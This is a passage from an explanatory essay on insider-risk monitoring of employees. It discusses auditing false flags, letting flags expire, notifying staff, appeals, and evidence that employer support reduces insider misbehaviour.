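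Error rates do not reveal which indicators the system uses or where its thresholds lie, so publishing them should not help thieves in the way some security staff will fear. The employer can give the detailed results only to auditors and employees' representatives. A greater danger is that the employer improves its figures by recording mistakes as correct flags, so the auditors should classify a sample of closed cases themselves, without seeing the analysts' verdicts.

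INSA also recommends regular testing, human oversight and clear communication with employees. It warns that acting on false positives without enough human review can create reputational and legal risks. Those risks make it easier to persuade employers to test their systems, even if they are more concerned about lawsuits than about whistleblowers.

### Letting flags expire and telling people about them

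A wrong flag can do harm for years if it raises the person's later scores. Kausar's system has a partial remedy, a trust score for each user that starts at 0.70. A confirmed false alarm adds 0.05, so the next alert needs slightly stronger evidence. A confirmed threat subtracts 0.18, which takes four false alarms to offset, and the score does not recover with time alone. If an analyst wrongly labelled the engineer's report a breach, she would stay easier to flag indefinitely.

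An employer could give flags less weight as they age. If a flag's weight halved every 90 days, it would have about 6% of its original effect after a year. This would also help a patient spy who takes a few files each year. To guard against that, the employer could let the analyst's judgement of the person expire but keep the file-transfer records for as long as the law allows. A later investigator could still find the transfers but would have to judge them afresh.

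An employee can correct a mistake only if she knows about it. General notices about monitoring, which some states already require, do not tell her that someone has searched her messages. Gelman and colleagues suggest that these notices could reduce accidental breaches and lead deliberate offenders to use other methods, but say this needs testing.

Individual notice would sometimes have to wait, because a thief who learns of an open investigation could destroy evidence. The employer could delay notice until the case closes, with a limit of perhaps 90 days that only someone outside the security team could extend. The employer need not report every automated score, since that might frighten people for no reason. A sensible rule would require notice when an analyst opens someone's messages or the software restricts their access.

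Suppose the employer wrongly flags 210 people in a year, analysts open the messages of half of them, and a fifth of those people appeal after receiving notice. That makes 21 appeals, a manageable number for a company with 10,000 staff. Whoever hears them needs the power to lift restrictions, correct the label and remove the case from the data used to train the next model. Otherwise, even if the engineer wins her appeal, her mislabelled case could still affect how the software scores the next whistleblower.

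Investigators can prevent some appeals by looking for innocent explanations from the start. The article *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that they consider evidence that contradicts their suspicion as well as evidence that supports it. Microsoft requires Purview's customers to acknowledge that they must investigate fully themselves and not rely only on the product's insights. The acknowledgement makes the employer responsible for investigating, but it gives the flagged employee no way to check whether the employer did so.

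### Reducing the reasons for grievance

Every safeguard discussed so far assumes the monitoring continues much as before. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) asked whether treating staff better could reduce the threat itself. Their study, conducted at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute with funding from the US Department of Defense, focused on "perceived organizational support". This is how far employees believe their employer values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

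The researchers found that in three well-known insider cases, the attackers' job engagement, ties to colleagues and sense of support all declined as events unfolded. They then surveyed members of a group of insider-threat professionals. One person from each organisation estimated how supported its employees felt and how often they committed digital theft or sabotage.

Across organisations, each extra point of support on a five-point scale was associated with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95% confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). Fairness in pay, decisions and everyday treatment had a weaker link to misbehaviour (slope −0.35).

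This is weak evidence for a large claim. Only 23 organisations gave usable answers, and only 22% of those answered every question, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. The same person rated both support and misbehaviour, and someone who likes their employer may rate it favourably on both. Misbehaviour could also reduce support, for example if theft makes an employer stricter and employees then feel less supported. Moore and colleagues caution that they can't generalise the result to other organisations and haven't shown that support causes the difference.

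*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* makes a stronger claim, that the wider literature is convincing enough for employers to act now. This claim rests largely on research about job satisfaction, commitment and ordinary misconduct at work. The paper also reports a later survey in which insider-risk staff were concerned that relying too heavily on control could infringe employees' rights, reduce trust and drive away good people. The survey did not measure harm, but it does record the opinions of people who run these programmes.

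The article recommends pairing each form of control with a form of support. For example, an employer that punishes rule-breaking would also offer a confidential grievance procedure, and one that monitors employees would also give them more say over their own work. Fair treatment is unlikely to stop a spy paid by a foreign government or an employee who steals for money. But little is lost if support fails to prevent theft, because happier employees are also more likely to stay and do their jobs well, whereas a wrong risk score has no such side benefit.

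The stated aim of some programmes is to offer help before punishment. Dan Velez of Everfox told MeriTalk that the ideal is to give a struggling employee the resources they need and "get them back into the seat". Some programmes also look for signs that a person may be suicidal, in which case an early conversation could save a life. For accidental breaches, Purview lets an analyst send a reminder or a link to training instead of opening a case.

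If an employer scans private messages to find people who need help, employees who know about it may stop writing honestly to colleagues when they are in distress. HR can also end up treating a disagreement as a psychological problem, for example if it responds to the engineer's anger about the pump by offering her counselling. An employer can avoid both problems by offering confidential support to everyone and keeping the people who provide it separate from the security team.

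Rod Trent, a security blogger, argues in *Insider Risk Programs Are Mostly About Monitoring, Not Culture* (2026) that security teams prefer monitoring because they can buy it and count its alerts, whereas overwork and fear of speaking up are problems for other departments. He thinks people who feel watched become less willing to report failures. He gives no data, but he proposes a way for people to raise problems without risking their careers. That would suit the engineer, who needs someone outside her manager's team to test the pump.
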